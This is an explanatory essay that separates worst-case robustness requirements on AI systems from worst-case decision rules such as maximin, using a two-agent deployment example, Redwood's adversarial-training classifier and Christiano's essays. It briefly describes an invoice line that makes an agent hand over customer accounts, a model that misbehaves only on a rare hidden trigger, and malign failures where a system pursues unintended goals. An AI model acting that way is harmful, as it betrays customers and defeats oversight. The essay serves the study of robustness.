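# The difference between worst-case robustness of AI systems and worst-case reasoning about AI risk

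## Two questions about the worst case

The phrase "worst case" has two uses in AI safety. Engineers apply it to systems. A system has worst-case robustness if it behaves acceptably on every request, document or situation in some set, including the rarest and the most hostile. People deciding what to do about AI, such as a company about to release a product or a government considering a ban, apply the phrase to their own options. They use worst-case reasoning about risk when they compare those options by the worst that could follow from each. The strictest form of this reasoning is the maximin rule, which Bostrom (2013) states in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* as "Choose the action that has the best worst-case outcome".

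The term "worst case" comes up in two different questions. The first is what an AI system must do on its worst input. An answer is a specification, and testers can sometimes show that a particular system fails to meet it. The second is how people should choose when they don't know how things will turn out. An answer is a rule for choosing, and philosophers and economists argue over such rules without running any system.

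The European Union's AI Act treats the two questions separately. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), which is what someone weighing a decision needs to know. It also requires high-risk systems to be resilient when outsiders try to change their outputs, for instance with inputs designed to cause a mistake (European Commission, *Article 15*). This second provision is a requirement on the system itself, but it is weaker than worst-case robustness because it requires an "appropriate level" and doesn't cover every input.

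Other writers pass from one question to the other within a page. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, first describes the technical problem as keeping the behaviour of AI systems acceptable under worst-case conditions. A few lines later, he concludes that the burden of proof is "sharply asymmetric and precautionary", because some harms would be irreversible. Both statements may be right, but the second concerns how much evidence people should demand before they act, and a person could accept one and dispute the other. Critics also move between the two questions. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, attacks the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. His main complaint, that this leaves out half of the cost-benefit comparison, is about how people choose. Towards the end he also blames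 the habit for "bad systems design", but he doesn't argue separately about what designers should require of a system.

### Inputs, states and probabilities

An input is anything a system has to act on, such as a request, a document, an observation or a situation. The AI Act's definition of "input data" covers both data provided to a system and data the system acquires directly, so it includes a web page that an AI system opens on its own initiative as well as a question that a customer types. A system's worst input is the possible input that would cause its worst behaviour, even if nobody has ever sent it.

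A state of the world is one complete way the facts outside the decision-maker's control could turn out. It includes which inputs a system will receive, who is using the system, what competitors do, how the public reacts and anything else that affects the result. A single state can include millions of inputs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces states with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker chooses between two options, taking it or leaving it, but the weather determines which of two states holds, rain or no rain. Each pair of an option and a state gives an outcome. A walker who takes the umbrella stays dry but has to carry it, while one who leaves it has free hands but gets wet if it rains.

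The walker needs probabilities to go further. The word "probability" has several senses, and the most important for decisions about new technology is the one Bostrom adopts, which is roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In his example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is risky for you even if it is in fact empty. Probabilities in this sense do not require a long record of past cases, so they can be applied to advanced AI, which has no such record.

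Expected value puts probabilities and outcomes together. Give each outcome a number for how good it is, multiply that number by the probability of the state that leads to it, and add up the results. If $V(a,s)$ is the value of the outcome of option $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s)$ is the probability of that state, then

$$EV(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,V(a,s).$$

The encyclopedia assigns a value of 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to being wet, and 10 to being dry and free. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Someone who chooses by expected value therefore takes the umbrella.

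If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes (free and dry is best, wet is worst) and the chance of rain stay the same. But taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so it is now better to leave it. The advice changes because getting wet is less bad than before, compared with the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Expected value depends on how far apart the values of the outcomes are as well as on their order, so the sizes of the numbers in the example below matter.

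### Forecasts of catastrophe

People often confuse these two ideas with a third, pessimism. The umbrella example shows that a forecast, even a pessimistic one, isn't enough to decide what to do. In both versions the walker thinks rain is more likely than not, but by expected value should take the umbrella in only one of them.

A pessimistic forecast about AI is a claim that catastrophe is probable, and evidence can support or undermine it. It does not specify how a system must behave, and it is not a rule for making decisions, although any rule that uses probabilities needs a forecast.

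Worst-case requirements do not depend on the worst case being likely. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, gives the example of cryptographers, who design their methods on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. A cryptographer can agree that this is unrealistically pessimistic and that probably nobody is reading the messages. The assumption is still useful because a method that keeps a message private from such an eavesdropper will also keep it private in easier circumstances, but the converse does not hold.

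Planning for bad outcomes does not depend on a pessimistic forecast either. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials plan around "reasonable worst-case scenarios", the worst plausible versions of each risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In their scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. They estimate a 5% to 25% chance of this happening over five years, so they are preparing for a pandemic that will probably not happen in that time. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, states that its scenarios "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

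AI researchers who focus on bad scenarios may even be the ones who think catastrophe fairly unlikely. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat when the problem is far too hard or very easy, and steepest where success and failure are equally likely. Extra work does the most good on the steep part. A researcher who thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely should then work on scenarios that are worse than expected, because those lie nearer the steep part, while one who thinks catastrophe more likely than not should work on scenarios that are better than expected. The argument depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which he assumes. Shlegeris did report in 2021 that many prominent researchers who put the chance of catastrophe well below 50% concentrated on surprisingly bad scenarios, often for about this reason. He credits Mary Phuong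 with the distinction between when to believe that things will go badly and when to work on scenarios in which they do.

In 2013, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for the total risk of existential catastrophe this century (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, though he stressed that they relied heavily on subjective judgment. These estimates make catastrophe less likely than not, but he argued that reducing the risk should dominate other aims for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, because the loss would be so large. His argument uses expected value, and he rejects maximin in the same paper.

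### A company with two agents

The rest of the comparison uses one example, in which a company has built two AI agents, A and B, that carry out tasks for customers with little supervision. The company can deploy A, B, or neither.

A is the more useful agent, but it fails badly on one rare input. For example, an invoice containing a peculiar line of text might make A hand over the customer's accounts to the sender. B never fails badly on any input, but is slightly less useful day to day as a result. This trade-off is realistic. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists accuracy and robustness against attackers among the qualities that nobody can maximise at the same time. The amount of usefulness B gives up is an assumption here.

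The world is in exactly one of three states. In ordinary use, customers send ordinary inputs and nothing goes wrong. In the attack state, somebody is looking for A's bad input and will find it if A is deployed. In the social-harm state, deploying either agent sets off a wider harm to society, however well the agent behaves. The payoffs measure net benefit to everyone affected, in arbitrary units, compared with deploying nothing.

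| Option | Ordinary use (98.5%) | Attacker finds A's bad input (1%) | Wider social harm (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy A | 100 | −4,900 | −5,900 |
| Deploy B | 90 | 90 | −5,910 |
| Deploy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry for an agent is its usefulness minus any damage. A's usefulness is 100 and B's is 90. A successful attack does 5,000 units of damage, so A's payoff in the attack state is 100 − 5,000 = −4,900. B's payoff there is still 90, because the attacker has no successful attack to find. The social harm costs 6,000 units whichever agent the company has deployed, so A's payoff is 100 − 6,000 = −5,900 and B's is 90 − 6,000 = −5,910. B's is ten lower because B is ten units less useful. The bottom row is zero throughout because the company has added neither usefulness nor damage.

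The probabilities are rather optimistic, with 98.5% on all going well. They are the same whichever option the company takes, which is why the states are worded with an "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that no state rule out any option. "Deployment would harm society" meets this requirement, but "deployment has harmed society" would not, because it rules out deploying nothing.

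The 1% is the probability that an attacker will search for an input on which A fails and find one. It is not the share of inputs on which A fails, which could be one in a trillion. With a share that small, A would almost never fail on random inputs, but an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Shlegeris makes the general point that the rarity of weak spots is no comfort when something is searching for them.

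The literature on AI risk has a recognised category for harms like the one in the social-harm state, where the agent does nothing wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls them structural risks. They arise when many agents interact and no single one is at fault, and their drivers are things like incentives and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which AI gradually displaces people from the systems society runs on, with no sudden jump in capability, until humanity has permanently lost its influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour is often not enough to assess risk, because outcomes also depend on the people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives around it. These works make the category credible, but they do not provide the 0.5% figure. The *International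 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has a similar category of "systemic risks", cautions that including a risk does not imply that it is likely.

The table simplifies in two other ways that a critic could fairly object to. It assumes this one company can prevent the social harm by holding back, whereas most accounts describe harm that many deployments cause together, and a rival's product might cause it anyway. The table also uses a large but limited loss of 6,000 units. Someone concerned about human extinction would use a far larger number, which could outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation, whereas moderate numbers let all three columns affect the result.

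We can now use the table to test the claim that answering one of the two questions does not settle the other. The claim would be false if anyone who required an agent to behave acceptably on its worst input also had to rank the company's three options by their worst payoffs. It would also be false if anyone who ranked the options that way had to require a robust agent.

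## Worst-case robustness as a requirement on a system

Anyone who requires an agent to behave acceptably on its worst input has to specify which inputs count, how to measure bad behaviour, and how much of it is acceptable. Let $f$ be the system and $X$ the set of inputs. The loss $L(f,x)$ is a number that measures how badly $f$ behaves on input $x$, and the threshold $t$ is the largest loss that is still acceptable. The system is worst-case robust if

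$$\max_{x \in X} L(f,x) \le t.$$

This means the loss is at most $t$ on every input in $X$. A system fails if its loss exceeds $t$ on even one input, however rarely anyone sends that input.

### Average, percentile and worst case

Two weaker standards take account of how often each input turns up. Write $D$ for the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. An average-case standard limits the mean loss,

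$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(f,x)] \le t,$$

while a percentile standard asks the loss to stay within the threshold on some large share of the inputs that arrive, for example 99.9% of them:

$$P_{x \sim D}\,(L(f,x) \le t) \ge 0.999.$$

Engineers who keep large online services running often use percentiles, for instance to track how long users wait for a response.

Suppose the company from the earlier example scores its two agents on each input, from 0 for perfect handling to 1,000 for giving away a customer's accounts, and sets the threshold at 10. Agent A scores 1,000 on the peculiar invoice, which is one in a trillion inputs, and 1 on everything else. Agent B scores 2 on everything.

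| Agent | Average loss | 99.9th-percentile loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | just over 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A passes the average and percentile standards and fails the worst-case one. The bad invoice adds only about a billionth to A's average, and the percentile standard ignores it completely. In fact A beats B on both of the weaker standards, so a team that tuned its agents to do well on either would end up with A. (These scores grade single inputs. The payoffs in the company's earlier table value a whole deployment, so the two sets of numbers are on different scales.)

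The weaker standards also depend on who is sending the inputs. If an attacker learns about the invoice and sends nothing else, A's average loss goes from just over 1 to 1,000, although A hasn't changed. The worst-case standard doesn't have this dependence, because it is equivalent to an average-case standard that must hold for every distribution over $X$. The average loss can never exceed the largest loss, and the two are equal when the distribution puts all its weight on the worst input.

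### What the definition leaves open

The choice of $X$ is the threat model, which defines the inputs or attackers the requirement covers. If the company leaves the peculiar invoice out of $X$, agent A passes. Calling a system robust therefore means very little unless one also states the threat model.

Daniel Ziegler led the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 interview, he described two very different threat models to Filan. Academic researchers typically study image classifiers and take $X$ to be a set of pictures plus every version of them with changes too small for a person to notice. A classifier could meet that requirement and still fail on a photograph taken from an odd angle. Ziegler's team instead picked one kind of failure and tried to rule it out on any input.

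The threshold matters just as much, since agent B passes at $t = 10$ but neither agent passes at $t = 1$. People who care only about catastrophes often use a yes-or-no loss and require it to be 0 everywhere. This loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, including small slips. Its average is the probability of a catastrophe on an input drawn from $D$, which Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate.

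Deciding which failures count is harder. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. His training scheme relies on a judge who reads a record of what the agent observed and did, and marks it as catastrophic or not. A commenter pointed out that if the judge looks only at outcomes, and the environment can do anything, then for every catastrophe some environment produces it whatever the agent does. A pedestrian can leap in front of even the most careful driver, for example, so no agent could meet such a requirement.

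Christiano's conditions avoid this. The judge should mark a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and we have a right to expect it to handle the observations it received. This makes the requirement possible to meet, but the judge has to work out what an agent could reasonably have foreseen. For powerful systems, Christiano thinks the judge would have to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system under test.

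Whatever the company decides on these questions, the definition contains only a system, a set of inputs, a loss and a threshold. It doesn't include the probability of a catastrophe or compare building the system with not building it. The company could deploy A despite learning that it fails, or decide not to release B despite learning that it passes, without contradicting the definition.

### Christiano's case for the requirement

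In 2018 Christiano explained why he wanted worst-case robustness from powerful systems. If one of them fails catastrophically, it may quickly do irreversible damage. Good average performance on the training distribution doesn't rule this out, because the system may fail on inputs unlike the ones it trained on, or with a small probability on familiar ones. An average is a fair summary of the harm from failures when engineers can find out about them, fix the system and carry on, but they can't do that after an irreversible failure.

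Christiano aims to eliminate only some failures. He calls a failure benign if the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, and malign if it keeps competently pursuing a goal nobody intended. Agent A's failure is benign, even though a customer loses their accounts, because an outsider exploits A's confusion. Christiano compares benign failures to security vulnerabilities. They can be extremely serious when the stakes are high, but he thinks eliminating them in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures worry him more because they systematically work against human values. He also thinks they are less likely and may be avoidable even on the worst input.

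This makes the requirement much narrower and perhaps much more feasible, but it depends on distinguishing the two kinds of failure, and Christiano admits that they can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every available strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction looks like ordinary incompetence, but it leads the search to apply all of the system's intelligence to the wrong target, which is a malign failure. He hopes the distinction will be clearer for corrigible systems, which are roughly systems that let people correct them, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

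The most obvious way to pursue the requirement is adversarial training. An adversary, which can be a person or another program, searches for inputs that make the system fail, and the developers train the system on those inputs. But the adversary may miss some. Christiano imagines that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A day of searching would then find 16 failures, and doubling the search time would find only one more. If the outside world can search a million times as hard, it would find 36, of which 20 would be new to the developers.

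Another method is verification, which means trying to prove that no bad input exists. Such proofs are very hard to produce for large neural networks, and somebody has to define precisely what counts as bad. Christiano also considers looking inside the system to see under what conditions it would misbehave. Filan quotes a hypothetical case from Redwood's work that shows why this might help. A model misbehaves only when a standard mathematical fingerprint of its input starts with 80 zeros in binary, which happens for about one input in a million billion billion. Testers trying inputs would almost certainly never find such an input, but someone who could read the model's internals might notice the rule.

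One commenter on the 2018 essay thought that developers might meet the standard this way but would struggle to confirm it. They suspected that a guarantee would take vastly more checks than training the system did, and that the gap would widen in more complex environments. The reply was that this need not hold if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. If almost any model has a nearby version that never does the terrible thing, most of the effort still goes into making it good at its job. The commenter conceded that the amount of checking wasn't clearly an obstacle. Christiano himself named the difficulty of worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might be impossible.

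### Can any system meet it?

In 2021, commenters on Shlegeris's post about reasons for worst-case assumptions had a similar disagreement. One said that assuming the worst often makes a problem much easier to think about, because theorems about average cases tend to be hard to prove. Another replied that in machine learning it usually makes the problem impossible, because of the no free lunch theorem.

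Roughly, this theorem holds that if the truth could follow any pattern, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. For example, suppose a program has studied a thousand emails and must now label a new one as spam or not. If we assume nothing about the world, then whatever the program answers, some possible world agrees with all thousand emails and makes that answer wrong. The same is true for every later email. So when $X$ includes every possible world, every program has a terrible worst case.

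David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, drew the opposite conclusion from the theorem, arguing that it makes worst-case problems too easy because even a brute-force search is optimal by the worst-case criterion. The commenter jsteinhardt, in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, accepted that the best worst-case solution might be easier to find, but objected that we want an acceptable solution, and that the best worst case will usually be unacceptably bad. Dalrymple agreed that optimising for the worst case is usually easier than optimising for the average, but that satisficing (reaching a fixed standard) for the worst case is harder, and in machine learning typically impossible.

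Suppose the company builds three more agents, whose worst losses are 900, 950 and 1,000. The first has the best worst case, but none of the three is acceptable because the threshold is 10. Minimising the worst loss always selects an agent from a list like this, even when a threshold would rule out all of them.

jsteinhardt also pointed out that any solution that is acceptable in the worst case is acceptable on average. The proof takes one line:

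$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(f,x)] \le \max_{x \in X} L(f,x) \le t.$$

Agent A shows that the converse fails. The implication itself holds for the same loss and threshold, and only if $D$ never produces an input from outside $X$. If the company required an average loss below 1.5, for example, agent B would fail even though it meets the worst-case requirement at a threshold of 10.

One participant in the thread suggested requiring low regret, a worst-case demand that learning systems can meet. Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and the total loss of the best option, in hindsight, from some comparison group. Suppose a program follows the advice of $d$ forecasters over $T$ days. If all of them are wrong every day, the program will be too, and no method can prevent that. But an algorithm called Hedge, which shifts weight towards forecasters who have done well so far, keeps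 its regret to the order of $\sqrt{T \log d}$ on every possible sequence of days, including one chosen by an adversary. Quadrupling the number of days only doubles this bound, so the regret per day shrinks towards zero.

This guarantee holds in the worst case, but only relative to the forecasters. If every forecaster recommends something disastrous, a program with no regret will still cause a disaster. The same commenter hoped that "don't deliberately murder anyone" would also be a sensible worst-case demand, since it asks for much less than good performance everywhere, but thought it was not yet clear whether it was feasible. Christiano has a similar reason for concentrating on malign failures.

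### Redwood's classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes an early attempt to come close to meeting the requirement with a language model. The researchers wanted a story-writing program that would never injure a character, with fictional injury as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. They took GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small language model by current standards, and trained it further on fan fiction. It read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, judged whether that sentence introduced a new injury. If it did, the program discarded the sentence and tried again until the classifier accepted one.

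The researchers took their story openings from about 300 GB of fan fiction, favouring passages where an injury seemed likely because injuries are rare in ordinary text. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they used a different kind of attack on the latest classifier, had people label the results, and trained a new classifier on all the data so far. In one kind of attack, contractors wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier would miss, and could watch its score change as they edited. In another, the language model GPT-3 rewrote passages containing injuries in several ways, and people checked the versions that the classifier failed to flag. This was much faster than writing new passages by hand.

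A classifier that rejected every sentence would meet the requirement but be useless. The team therefore also asked people to judge the quality of the filtered stories, and found that strict filtering reduced it only slightly. Robustness required less sacrifice here than it does for agent B, probably because the program could write another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one.

Ziegler told Filan that the team wanted "as many nines as we can", meaning reliability of 99.9%, 99.99% and beyond on ordinary text. He contrasted this with academic robustness tests, where a typical score under attack might be around 50%. The extra nines matter because a system that is 99.9% reliable still fails about a thousand times in a day when it acts a million times.

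Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". Adversarial training made no measurable difference to reliability on ordinary text. The classifier became somewhat better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, though less than the team had hoped, and Ziegler thought it had probably made little progress against some other attacks. The year before, a commenter on Shlegeris's post had expected full robustness to be impossible with the techniques then available, and thought a model that also had to stay accurate couldn't withstand even a fairly restricted attacker. The results fit that prediction, but one experiment with small models can't establish that the requirement is impossible to meet. A better result couldn't have shown that the classifier met the requirement either, because the threat model covered any text a person might write and the contractors could try only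 a tiny part of that.

Redwood had a loss it could more or less trust, because people can read a sentence and usually tell whether somebody gets hurt. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study in theory what happens without such a loss. They assume that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AI systems work with objectives that are partly wrong. They note that most known examples of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that developers can typically fix the objective afterwards. But they argue that once a system is capable enough, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. If they are right, a system could stay under the threshold on every input when tested against the loss its developers wrote down, and still be catastrophic by the standard those developers had in mind.

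## Maximin and other pessimistic rules for decisions

Suppose the company has finished testing and knows that A fails on the peculiar invoice and B doesn't. It still has to choose between deploying A, deploying B and deploying nothing. Based on the figures in its table, the expected values are 20 for A, 60 for B and 0 for deploying nothing, so if it chooses by expected value, it deploys B.

A pessimistic decision rule gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The company might want one because it dislikes risking large losses or doesn't trust the probabilities in the table.

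### Four pessimistic rules

The simplest is maximin, which economists associate with the statistician Abraham Wald. If $V(a,s)$ is the value of option $a$ in state $s$, as before, the decision-maker picks the option that achieves

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{s}\,V(a,s).$$

To apply maximin, the company finds the lowest payoff in each row of its table and chooses the row where that number is highest. The lowest payoffs are −5,900 for A, −5,910 for B and 0 for deploying nothing, so it deploys nothing. It would make the same choice even if the chance of the wider social harm were one in a billion, because the calculation uses no probabilities. The company also doesn't need exact payoffs if it can rank the outcomes from worst to best.

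Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an option in some state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff that any option would have given in that state. The decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{a}\,\max_{s}\,\Big[\max_{b}V(b,s)-V(a,s)\Big].$$

The largest regret is 5,900 for A and 5,910 for B, both in the social-harm state, where deploying nothing would have been best. The largest regret for deploying nothing is only 100, the usefulness A would have provided in ordinary use, so the company again deploys nothing.

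Maximin and minimax regret can recommend different choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can either add iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die either way. The example assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to land animals that drink the treated water.

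| Option | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin the officials do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Under minimax regret they add the chemical, because their largest possible regret is then 5, compared with 7 if they do nothing and the chemical would have worked. Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret as the right account of precaution, and like that it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes. Minimax regret requires more information than maximin, because calculating regret requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

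Maxmin expected utility uses probabilities, but it doesn't require the decision-maker to settle on one set of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, consider someone who has a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions. This person works out each option's expected value under every distribution in the set, keeps the lowest, and picks the option whose lowest is highest:

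$$\max_{a}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\,\sum_{s}P(s)\,V(a,s).$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences, one of which is new. Under the new axiom, someone who prefers option $f$ to option $g$ must keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an option that has the same outcome in every state. The classical version requires the preference to survive mixing with any third option. The weaker version allows for hedging, in which the third option does well in exactly the states where one of the other two does badly.

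Suppose the company's advisers agree on a 1% chance of the attack state, but their estimates of the chance of social harm range from 0.1% to 1%. Each agent has its lowest expected value at 1%, −10 for A and 30 for B, so the company deploys B. If one adviser had said 2%, B's lowest expected value would have been −30 and the company would have deployed nothing. The rule is the same as ordinary expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible distribution, because one of those distributions makes the worst state certain.

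The philosopher Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, works with a single set of probabilities but lets people differ in how much they care about the worse outcomes. In her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, the outcomes of an option run from worst to best with values $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$, and $p_i$ is the probability of getting outcome $i$ or better. The option's score is

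$$REU = u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

The score starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to match or beat, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. The function $r$ represents the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If $r(p)=p^2$, improvements that might not happen count for less than they do in expected value. If $r(p)$ is 0 unless $p$ is 1, only the worst outcome counts and the rule becomes maximin.

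Buchak gives the example of choosing between law school and music school. Success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer is worth 1, and failure at either is worth 0. The chance of success is 99% in law and 10% in music. Music school has a slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. With $r(p)=p^2$, law school scores 0.98 and music school 0.1, and law school would still score higher if success as a musician were worth 90. Buchak thinks someone with these chances could reasonably choose either. But she thinks maximin is unreasonable, because it gives no weight to the chance that things go well. She tentatively sets the limit of reasonable risk aversion at caring about the worse half of the outcomes roughly five times as much as the better half.

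Here is how the company's options fare under each rule.

| Rule | Deploy A | Deploy B | Deploy nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 20 | 60 | 0 | B |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −5,900 | −5,910 | 0 | Nothing |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 5,900 | 5,910 | 100 | Nothing |
| Maxmin expected utility (social harm 0.1% to 1%) | −10 | 30 | 0 | B |
| Risk-weighted expected utility ($r(p)=p^2$) | −59 | 30 | 0 | B |

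All of these rules rank a decision-maker's options using only the payoff of each option in each state, so by themselves they set no standard for how a machine must behave on each input. Maximin places A ten units ahead of B, even though A is the agent that gives away a customer's accounts.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The usual defence of maximin applies only to Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this from measurable risk in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster: a political scientist, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is hard to imagine anyone acting on the number.

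When the probabilities are unknown, one option is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, since there is no more reason to think the probabilities equal than unequal. Maximin avoids this problem because it doesn't use probabilities.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the appeal of maximin in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). You can choose between two gambles. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Being shot is worse than a slap on the wrist, so under maximin you take the second gamble. As Sunstein points out, this could be a mistake if you knew the probabilities. The first gamble might have a 99.99999% chance of paying $100, and the second might be just as likely to end in the slap. But if you have no idea of the probabilities, the second gamble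 seems sensible.

Maximin recommends the same choice if the first gamble pays $100 million, but that choice is much less obviously right. So ignorance of the probabilities can't be the whole explanation. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions under which maximin is plausible: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would be rejecting options with outcomes they could hardly accept. The gamble for $100 meets all three conditions for anyone who can do without an extra $50. The gamble for $100 million probably doesn't, because most people care a lot about that much money.

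Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances. He applied it to a thought experiment in which people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. He argued that this situation meets his conditions for using the rule, and that people in it would judge institutions by how well they treat the worst-off.

Precautionary principles call for action against possible serious harm before its probability is known, and they vary a lot in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by calling for precautionary measures and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. Critics have long complained that such statements don't specify when they apply. Gardiner responds with what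 he calls the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, which says that governments should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold.

He also requires that the threats be realistic. Otherwise, anybody who could invent a story in which a product leads to catastrophe could use the principle to ban it. According to Hopster, scholars of precaution disagree about a great deal, but all seem to accept a requirement of this kind.

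It is harder to say what "realistic" means. Sunstein notices that someone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability, although the principle is supposed to apply when people can't make such judgments. He suggests that we sometimes know a danger is trivial even if we can't put numbers on the others. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that standard decision theory treats every state as either possible or impossible, without explaining how to tell which. They propose letting states belong to the list of possible states by degrees. This works well enough for expected value and minimax regret, but when they weight the payoffs in maximin by these degrees, the results often violate conditions that they think any reasonable rule should meet. Anyone who uses maximin therefore still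 has to decide which states to include, and that decision can change which option the rule picks. For example, if the company dismisses the wider social harm as far-fetched, its worst case becomes −4,900 for A and 90 for B, so under maximin it deploys B.

Gardiner thinks climate change is a good case for his principle because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, warming could be catastrophic, and the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, are manageable by comparison. He thinks the public argument over climate policy is largely about whether these conditions hold. A 2009 reply, *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution.

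### Harsanyi and the flight to Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagines that you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there, with a tiny chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome is a poor job if you stay and death if you fly, so maximin requires you to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much you would prefer the job in Chicago. The same reasoning would forbid you from ever crossing a street, because a car might hit you.

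Harsanyi's basic objection is that maximin lets an extremely improbable outcome determine the decision. A small enough chance of a plane crash should not stop you from flying, but under maximin any chance above zero does.

This is a convincing case against using maximin for every decision, but Rawls never recommended that. Airlines have accident statistics, and you care a lot about the difference between the two jobs, so the flight fails two of his conditions for using maximin. Harsanyi agrees that maximin gives reasonable advice in some situations. He claims that expected value gives nearly the same results in all of them, and that it does better whenever the two rules differ sharply.

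Rawls also replied to Harsanyi's examples about fairness by saying that he meant maximin for large questions about the structure of society. In one example, a doctor has a single dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. With the dose, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Rawls's principle gives the dose to the patient with cancer, who is worse off. Harsanyi answered that scale makes no difference, because a country faces the same choice when it decides which of several hundred thousand patients should have priority.

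Harsanyi rejects the restricted rule because he thinks nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose one of two free bets. One pays $100 if candidate X wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if X loses. If you take the first, you are acting as if X has at least an even chance of winning, and if you take the second, at most an even chance. In his view, someone who follows maximin is likewise acting as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so.

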